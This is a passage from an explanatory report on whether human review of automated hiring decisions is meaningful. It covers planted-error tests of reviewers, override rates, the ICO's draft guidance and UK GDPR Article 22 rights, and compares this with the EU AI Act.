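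The employer should also plant some correct scores, because a manager who overrode everything would catch all 30 errors. Another 30 cases would be too few to measure an *f* as small as 0.2%, but enough to identify a manager who routinely disagrees with the tool.

Regulators have begun to recommend tests of this kind. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls them mystery shopping and suggests that organisations repeatedly introduce misleading data or outputs and check that reviewers detect them. The EDPS recommends regular "anomaly injections" and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. It had earlier pointed to Threat Image Projection, which is used with staff who screen X-ray images for dangerous items. The software inserts a fictional threat at unpredictable intervals, and the screener learns immediately whether they spotted it. The EDPS explains that this keeps people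 alert as well as testing them.

### How a planted test can go wrong

Reviewers may recognise the planted cases, because invented candidates tend to have tidy CVs and no online presence, and their applications may all arrive at the same time. If a rubber-stamper spots 10 of the 30 as fakes and corrects them, and catches her usual 5% of the rest, she will score 11 out of 30 instead of one or two. An employer can make this less likely by spreading the cases over several months and varying how it writes them. Recognition also matters less if reviewers know that tests happen but can't tell when, because they then have a reason to read every application properly.

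The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are absurd, the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches mistakes, and if only an expert could detect them, a competent manager will look careless. The fairest errors to plant are probably the kinds the tool has already made. For example, an employer that has found it misreading foreign qualifications can plant more mistakes of that type.

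Many real errors are harder to define than a missed licence. A tool may wrongly predict that a candidate lacks resilience, and nobody can prove it wrong if the candidate never gets the job. Similarly, if police protect a woman whom VioGén rates as high risk and no violence follows, the protection may have worked or the rating may have been too high. A planted test measures whether reviewers catch clear mistakes, which is only part of what an employer wants to know.

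Another test doesn't require knowing the right answer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority and the EDPS both suggest having reviewers regularly decide some cases without the system, like the loan officer who never saw the scores. If a manager departs from the tool in 20 of 100 applications when the scores are hidden, but only once in a comparable batch when she can see them, the employer knows roughly how much the tool influences her and has to explain that influence. Some of it may be legitimate, if the tool has a test result that she lacks.

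The test should not harm real candidates. If an employer lowers a real applicant's score to see whether the manager notices, and she doesn't, the applicant loses his chance of the job. A fictional candidate can also do harm by taking one of the 40 interview places from a real one. The employer therefore has to withdraw the planted applications before the manager fills the places, and let her reconsider whoever was next. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies only when this will not affect individuals or impair reviewers' performance. Thirty test cases at five minutes each also take two and a half hours, and the employer should give the manager that much extra time so that she doesn't spend less on real applicants.

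Reviewers may resent the test or become more timid. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, so organisations need to take care over how they monitor and how they explain it. Polish clerks learned that someone would examine their corrections, which gave them an obvious reason not to make any. In a planted test, agreeing with the tool is the mistake, so reviewers have a reason to correct it, but only if managers use the results to improve reviews and don't punish whoever scored lowest.

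A catch rate is also not the legal test, because a manager can read an application carefully and still agree with a wrong score. The careful reviewer in the table missed about six of the 30 planted errors. If the logs show that she opened those six applications and spent several minutes on each, she reviewed them and made mistakes. If she never opened them, six real candidates in the same position would have received automated decisions, even though she caught most of the errors.

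### Rejected candidates need their own figures

An overall catch rate can hide a complete lack of review for the people who most need it. Suppose the manager who studies green candidates and glances at reds is tested with 30 planted errors: 15 weak candidates the tool has marked green and 15 strong candidates it has marked red. She catches 40% of the errors overall, which suggests a mediocre reviewer, but all 12 of her catches are among the candidates marked green, where her rate is 80%.

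The same applies to the override rate, the time per case and the recorded reasons. If an employer reports a single average for each measure, the result will mostly reflect how its managers treat the candidates they like. The EDPS tells organisations to include both positive and negative outcomes when they select decision logs for audit. For recruitment, the sample should have enough rejections from each stage to analyse separately, because a manager might read every application just below the interview cut-off and none near the bottom.

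Employers should also compare how often reviewers follow the algorithm for different groups of candidates. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations responding to the Dutch consultation described reviewers following the algorithm for some groups but not for others, similar to the selective adherence in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments.

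Testing for bias with real applicants can require sensitive data. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a Dutch study of tools that select people or cases for closer checks, reports that a few public bodies said data protection law made it complicated to use such data to look for bias. An employer can instead give two fictional applicants equivalent CVs and the same wrong score, vary only the name, and see which error the manager corrects, without recording any real person's ethnicity. The employer would need to combine the results of many such pairs, because a single pair provides almost no evidence.

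### Why the ICO recommends samples and rejects spot checks

After its 2024 audits, the ICO encouraged developers to review samples of their tools' outputs, but in its 2026 draft guidance it says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough for meaningful human involvement.

The advice is consistent, because sampling tests the system and doesn't involve a person in each decision. If an employer checks a random 1,000 of 10,000 scores and finds 100 wrong, it learns that the tool's error rate is about 10% and can expect roughly 900 more errors among the other 9,000. But it doesn't know which candidates those errors affect, and nobody has reviewed any of those 9,000 scores. The EDPS also objects that reviewers usually examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened.

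Employers still need to review samples. The ICO suggested combining random samples with reviews triggered by warning signs, such as ambiguous inputs, unexpected or missing grades, or performance figures that point to bias. Random samples can reveal faults that nobody suspected, and targeted reviews focus effort where faults are likely.

A random sample also makes the override rate much more informative. Corrected errors can't exceed total overrides, so the share of errors caught, *d*, can't exceed *R* divided by *e*. If the employer knows that its tool is wrong 10% of the time, an override rate of 0.59% means that the reviewer catches at most 5.9% of the errors, so the employer can identify the rubber-stamper without planting anything. This doesn't work for the good tool, where 0.60% divided by 0.5% gives a limit of 120%. The people who check the sample also need to judge the applications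 without seeing the scores, or they may repeat the tool's mistakes.

Employers can sample the reviewers' work too. The ICO told developers to set out in their policies how managers would sample and check human reviews. A senior recruiter might reread 50 rejections each month and compare her conclusions with the recorded reasons. This sampling checks the work of people who already review every case, so it doesn't conflict with the 2026 draft.

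Some Dutch public bodies add randomly chosen files to the ones their tool selects. One official interviewed for the *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* admitted that this is not at all efficient, but called it a necessary precaution against bias. If a risk profile picks out offenders very well, staff see only offenders and start to believe that people in general break the rules. An employer could likewise add a few random low scorers to the manager's reading list and hide their scores. Unlike a planted error, this involves real people and can only help them. It may also uncover strong candidates whom the tool scored too low, though it does not help the low scorers who aren't picked.

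### Plenty of proposals, few measurements

Regulators have already proposed most of the measurements an organisation would need. The EDPS asks for indicators that include the error detection rate and the override frequency, which correspond to *d* and *R*. It also wants organisations to record how often reviewers disagree with one another, analyse every override and have independent auditors examine the reviewers' role as well as the software. But its checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance, and it sets no minimum detection rate.

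The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. The guidance calls for continuous monitoring, including of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. It also offers examples and questions for organisations to work through, according to a Dutch government notice, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

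A fortnight later the authority applied the idea to the country's tax administration. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation attached to a letter of 8 August, counted more than 100 tools that the administration used to select cases for attention. The administration reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. For a small number it didn't know. The authority replied that the administration still had to assess whether the reported intervention was meaningful, and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. So a "yes" from over 75 tools told the regulator that people were present, but not what they did. (Not every tool needs a reviewer, because some selections have no significant effect on anyone.)

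Some organisations do not even know whether they use automated tools, so they can hardly know how many of the tools' errors their staff catch. Of the 50 public bodies that answered the questionnaire for the Dutch study, 22% said they used automated tools for selecting risks, 68% said they did not, and 10% did not know.

The closest thing to a planted test in a working organisation was an accident in Allegheny County, where call screeners received faulty risk scores. Too few of those scores were badly wrong to show how often staff would catch a gross error. The Joint Research Centre's experiment used real recruiters and bankers but gave them an artificial task. The VioGén audit produced an agreement rate from real police work, but the formula shows that such rates are ambiguous.

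For recruitment, the most useful missing figure is the share of the tool's errors that managers catch in ordinary work, reported separately for high- and low-scoring candidates and alongside the tool's error rate. The Dutch authority and the EDPS recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, but neither gives results from any organisation that has tried this on decisions about people. It would also help to know whether reviewers stay alert to real errors after a year of such tests, or just get better at spotting the planted ones.

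An employer could collect the first of these figures in one hiring season, but it would have little reason to publish a bad one. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that addresses this by requiring institutions to be open about whether their human oversight is genuine or merely symbolic, and to share the results of tests of how well it works.

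## Restoring review or admitting automation

The ICO gives two options to an employer that finds its managers rejecting low-scoring candidates without reading their applications. The employer can involve a human meaningfully in the decision about each candidate, or it can accept that the rejections are automated and apply the safeguards for automated decision-making. The ICO does not state a preference, but it does not allow the arrangement many employers have now, in which managers review the candidates they like and nobody tells the others that software rejected them.

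### What Article 22C gives a rejected candidate

Ben's application received a red label, and a manager rejected him at a glance, so the decision was automated. If the employer admits this, Ben is entitled to information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

The information has to be about Ben's own rejection. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance, says that repeating the privacy notice is not enough, because the notice describes how the system works in general. An adequate email might tell Ben that software scored his written answers at 42, that the employer interviewed people who scored 60 or more, that his answers about handling complaints lowered his score most, and that nobody read his application. It should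 also explain how to challenge the result. The employer can leave out the code and the exact weights. Inside Privacy notes that the draft advises against overly technical explanations, and the ICO accepts that employers don't have to reveal so much that candidates could game the test.

Making representations means Ben can give his side and supply anything the employer missed. He might point out that he ran a complaints desk for three years but called it "customer resolution". Human intervention means a person then looks at the decision again and can change it. The right to contest means the employer must have a process for challenging or appealing against the decision. Ben could use all three rights in one email, and the ICO expects the employer to respond without undue delay and within a month. The employer can take another two months if the request is complex or Ben has made several.

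In recruitment, a month can be too long to wait for a review. Suppose the employer rejects Ben on 1 May, he asks for a review on 8 May and the last job goes to somebody else on 20 May. A reply in early June could fall within the time limit and still be useless to him. The employer could avoid this by finishing its reviews before it fills the interview places, or by keeping a few places back. The ICO does not require either in its draft, though it tells organisations to consider how far people can reverse a decision's effects within a certain time.

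The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, part of its recruitment report, describes employers with partial safeguards. One used a chatbot for first interviews and emailed candidates about the decision and their right to human intervention, but had no method for handling the requests. Another had an online form for challenging automated decisions, but never directed candidates during recruitment to the privacy policy that described it.

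Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Some candidates may have accepted the result, and others may not have known there was anything to contest. An employer therefore can't treat a lack of challenges as proof that its tool is accurate.

### When the second look is a rubber stamp too

The ICO calls this later review human *intervention*, to distinguish it from human *involvement* before a decision takes effect. The same manager might do both jobs badly. If she opens Ben's email, sees the score of 42 and replies that the employer has "carefully reviewed" his application, she has rubber-stamped the decision a second time.

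The second review may even be harder to do well than the first. The reviewer knows the score and knows that her employer has already acted on it. Changing the result means admitting a mistake and finding room for another interview. At Cigna, for example, a second company doctor upheld the refusal of Nick van Terheyden's blood-test claim, and only an independent reviewer overturned it.

The wording of Article 22C helps Ben less than he might expect. It requires "human intervention" but omits the word "meaningful", which Article 22A uses to describe human involvement in the original decision. The same Act's parallel rules for law enforcement do require "meaningful human involvement" when a body relies on an exemption and reconsiders a decision itself. An employer could argue from this difference that Parliament intended Article 22C to require less. The ICO, however, says that intervention cannot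 be tokenistic. Its reading makes more sense, since a right to have somebody repeat the computer's answer would be worthless, but no court has confirmed it. Ministers could settle the point by regulation, because Article 22D lets them specify which measures do not satisfy a safeguard.

The draft guidance sets almost the same conditions for this reviewer as for one involved from the start, and adds that she should consider whatever Ben has sent in. She could still start with the score and look for reasons to agree with it. An employer could reduce that risk by giving the review to someone who had no part in the rejection and hiding the score until she has formed her own view. It could also plant a few fictional challenges to see whether she catches obvious errors.

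In *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, their 2019 post for the ICO, Binns and Gallo argue that a system too complex to explain may also be too complex to contest or review. If a model combines hundreds of features, Ben can't tell which to object to, and even a willing reviewer can't tell which went wrong. She can still read his application afresh and decide for herself. That would give him a human decision but would not locate the fault.

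Locating the fault matters because it may have affected other people. If Ben's challenge shows that the tool doesn't recognise "customer resolution" as complaints work, it has probably marked down other applicants who never complained. The ICO tells organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews, since frequent changes to decisions may point to a problem with the system. Binns and Gallo go further and say that an organisation may need to suspend a system that makes grave or frequent mistakes. Neither says outright that an employer should rescore the applicants who didn't complain, but without that step the correction helps only the person who complained.

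### Health, ethnicity and the remaining reason to claim a human

An employer can't always choose to admit automation. Article 22B bans significant decisions that are solely automated and based even partly on special category data, unless an exception applies. This data includes information about health, ethnicity, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation.

One exception is explicit consent. The statute requires the decision to be based *entirely* on data that the person has explicitly agreed to, so the exception, as worded, does not cover a candidate who consents only to the use of her health details. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful when she fears that she will not get the job if she refuses. An employer could perhaps solve this by letting candidates choose, without disadvantage, to have a person read their application, but it would then have to run both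 human and automated review.

The other exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, or that the law requires or authorises. In either case the organisation must also meet one of 23 "substantial public interest" conditions, such as preventing or detecting unlawful acts. A bank looking for fraud may well meet that condition. An employer sifting call-centre applicants would probably struggle to meet any of the 23.

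Article 22B also bars organisations from basing ADM on a "recognised legitimate interest", a public-interest purpose that the law has approved in advance. This affects employers less, because they can still use ordinary legitimate interests. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* cautions that an employer must be able to explain and justify that choice, which is available only if no special category data is involved.

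Keeping such data out is difficult when candidates write in their own words. An applicant may explain a two-year gap by mentioning cancer treatment, or list her work as a union representative. If the software uses that sentence, the score is based partly on special category data. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) says that even a small amount triggers the restriction. It gives the example of a fraud-detection system that doesn't normally handle such data but, because of its scale, sometimes processes details of people's health or union membership. The system needs an exception for those cases.

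An employer that sets out to infer a health condition from how candidates speak, or treats them differently because of such an inference, is processing health data even if the inference is wrong.

For most data, the 2025 reform gave employers less reason to claim that a human decides. Employers still have an incentive to exaggerate a manager's role when their tools process sensitive data such as health details, because meaningful human involvement takes the decision outside Article 22B, though the general rules on special category data still apply.

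An employer can deal with this properly by keeping free-text answers out of the scoring, or by sending every application that contains sensitive details to a person. The second solution is awkward because software would have to search the applications for health information to find them.

### The two routes for one housing association

All the figures in this example are invented. The housing association from the earlier example has 600 applicants, and its manager rejects all but the 150 highest scorers without reading their applications. She would need 5 minutes to review an application properly and 30 minutes to deal with a challenge, including the reply. Of the 450 rejected applicants, 30 deserved an interview, and a careful reviewer would spot 80% of those 30.

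If the association restores review, reading all 600 applications takes 50 hours and rescues 24 of the 30.

If it admits automation, reading the top 150 takes 12.5 hours. Suppose 45 of the rejected candidates then ask for a review, including 9 of the 30 whom the tool wrongly rejected. Reviewing their challenges takes another 22.5 hours, and a careful reviewer reinstates about 7 of those 9.

| | Review all 600 | Admit automation for the 450 |
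|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 50 hours | 35 hours, with 45 challenges |
| Mistakes corrected, out of 30 | 24 if the review is careful, 1 or 2 if it is a rubber stamp | About 7 if the reviews are careful |
| Consistency | Depends on the manager and on how tired she is | Same scoring for everyone, including the same mistakes |
| What a rejected candidate can demand | General data protection rights | Those rights and the Article 22C safeguards |

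Careful review takes 15 more hours and rescues 17 more people, which seems worthwhile. The figure of 1 or 2 for a rubber stamp assumes that the reviewer catches only 5% of the mistakes, as in the earlier comparison of override rates. If the association expects its reviewers to catch that few, it would correct more mistakes by admitting automation and reviewing challenges well.

Automation saves time only if there are fewer than 75 challenges, or one for every six rejected candidates. An employer that explained its decisions clearly and made challenges easy might reach that number, so it has a financial reason to do neither. This comparison also leaves out the cost of building a system that can explain each result, and of training reviewers for either route.

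Correcting mistakes only on request treats candidates unequally, even though the software scores them all in the same way. Those who ask will tend to be confident, fluent in English and aware of their rights. A strong candidate who assumes that employers never change their minds will not ask, and so stays rejected.

Oddly, the candidate has fewer rights if human review is restored. A person has then considered her application, so the law doesn't entitle her to a specific explanation or a second look, even if that person judged it badly. If the decision is admitted to be automated, she is entitled to both, but only because nobody considered her application in the first place.

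An employer can do both, by reviewing everyone and still offering an explanation and a second review to anybody it rejects. Two employers in the ICO's study already offered human review as a general way of settling disputes, although they did not think they were using ADM. Participants at the ICO's roundtable said that employers won't put safeguards in place if they are unsure whether their human involvement is meaningful. An employer that offers the safeguards anyway does not have to be right about whether its involvement is meaningful. The exception is where special category data is involved, because Article 22B then forbids the automated decision, and a later review does not make it lawful.

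### Green and Elish against the human in the loop

Some scholars think regulators ask the wrong thing of the people who oversee automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies worldwide that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful".

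Green argues that all of these policies assume people can tell a tool's good advice from its bad advice, which they mostly can't. Research shows that people follow bad advice and override good advice. He then argues that the policies do harm because they make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can point to the official who checks a tool's output instead of defending the tool's error rate, as it would have to if the tool acted alone. The agency and the supplier then avoid the question of whether anyone should use the tool at all.

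He wants governments to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the oversight they propose works. The public should then be able to scrutinise and reject the plan. He does not conclude that governments should let software decide alone. In recruitment, his proposal would mean that an employer could not cite its managers as a safeguard until it had tested how many of the tool's mistakes they catch.

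In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish is more concerned with the human operator of an automated system, whom she compares to a car's crumple zone, the part built to collapse in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators thought this meant the valve had closed, when it was stuck open. Many accounts blamed the operators, although the panel's design had misled them. She finds a similar pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to take over in a confusing situation.

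A hiring manager with 50 seconds per application is in a similar position. If the tool turns out to have rejected older applicants unfairly, her name is on every rejection. Under data protection law, the employer is responsible for the processing whether or not she approved the rejections, so she is not legally to blame in the way Elish describes. But the employer could still discipline her, or tell its regulator that a manager who ignored her training was at fault.

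Green's claim about human ability is too broad if he means that review can't work. The call screeners in Allegheny County followed wrong risk scores less often than correct ones, partly because they could check the scores against other information. An employer can create similar conditions, at least in part, by making managers read applications before they see scores and giving them time to do so. Green could reasonably answer that few organisations provide such conditions and fewer check whether they work. He is still right to demand evidence, though he is somewhat too pessimistic.

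Defenders of human review also point out that removing the reviewer takes away a chance to stop a mistake before it hurts anyone. A person can notice that an applicant is unusual, ask a question or hear an explanation. After the decision, the applicant has to discover the mistake and prove it. In its response to the ICO's draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a US campaign group, adds that a human can be asked to explain their reasoning and held clearly liable, while generative AI systems can't offer similar explanations.

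This argument applies only to reviewers who do some reasoning. A manager who approved a red label without reading the answers cannot explain the rejection any better than the software can, and her presence may stop the candidate from learning that software made the decision. The candidate would lose nothing if she were removed, and he would gain a right to challenge the decision under Article 22C.

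### Too narrow or too permissive?

EPIC mainly objects that the UK rules cover too few systems. It fears a "massive loophole" in which a person presses a button and the software makes every meaningful decision.

The ICO reads the law as already covering rubber-stamped decisions like these, so the loophole lies more in enforcement than in scope. An employer classifies its own decisions, and the candidate sees only that a manager signed the email. EPIC's complaint about scope is stronger for decisions in which a person does think but is still swayed by the score, because Article 22C gives people no protection in those cases. American judges may have been swayed in this way when they saw COMPAS scores before sentencing.

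EPIC also argues that the ICO underestimates the burden of fighting a wrong decision. People have to find the right process, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support in the meantime. A lost job may be impossible to recover once somebody else has it. This objection is hard to answer, since the UK reform relies on people challenging decisions after they are made. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

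The government wanted that change. *Automated decision making*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the government's description of a "more permissive framework" for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *UK data reform*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that the old restrictions conflicted with the government's ambition to automate public services, and that the reform aims to let organisations automate significant decisions in more settings.

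Businesses mostly cite speed and certainty. Employers told the ICO that automation had brought them significant benefits, according to Business News Wales' *ICO report highlights safeguards for automated decision making in hiring process*. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites a survey in which 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. The survey covered AI in general, so it can't show how many firms the old Article 22 had held back.

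The estimated savings are small. The ICO cites a government estimate that the legislation will save businesses about £4.7 million a year in legal advice on using AI. It also estimates that 44,000 UK businesses use ADM and that each will spend £111 on reading the new guidance. If those businesses received the whole saving, each would gain about £107 a year, so the first year's saving would roughly pay for the reading. The larger benefits, such as faster hiring and cheaper public services, may well be real, but the assessment gives no total for them. It also gives no figure for the harm to people whom the systems wrongly refuse. It notes that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

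The permissive regime is easier to defend as a way to encourage honesty than as a way to save legal fees, because employers now have less reason to pretend that a human made the decision. Whether this works depends on how many employers now admit to using automated decision-making. The ICO carried out its recruitment study mostly under the old law, so the findings don't show how many do.

### How the EU differs

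In the EU, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including most tools that evaluate candidates. These duties apply in addition to Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and says that overseers should be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness is a modest aim, since 20 hours of AI training did not stop physicians from following planted errors. Green's criticism also applies, because the article makes people responsible for oversight without requiring anyone to show that they can do it.

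Article 14 also doesn't require a person to consider every candidate. An employer might satisfy it with a well-trained overseer who watches how the system performs and steps in when something looks wrong. That oversight would not meet the ICO's test for meaningful involvement in each rejection, and the rejections would probably still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 26 requires employers that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, to monitor those systems, and to keep their logs for at least six months if the employers control the logs. Employers must also tell people when such a system makes decisions about them *or helps to make them*. This last duty partly achieves what EPIC wants, because a candidate would learn about the software even if a manager had read her application carefully.

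None of this helps job candidates yet, because an amending law that took effect in July postponed the duties for recruitment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Until then, regulators rely mainly on the GDPR. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recently warned a company that was considering a tool to score and rank CVs. The company had described it as a support tool and said that a human would always make the final decision. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, the AEPD replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion. The warning carried no penalty, but it came before the company had started using the tool, whereas the ICO found out what British managers were doing after they had rejected people.

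The EU may also loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may take them. The permitted grounds would still be contract, law and explicit consent. The main change is that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. That would remove a common objection to automated hiring, since a human can nearly always read an application. EU employers still could not rely on legitimate interests, as UK employers can.

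The proposal is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it. Regulators are not waiting for it to pass. Privacy Track expects the EU's coordinated enforcement on recruitment in 2027 to check whether human review is real and whether employers apply the safeguards in Article 22.
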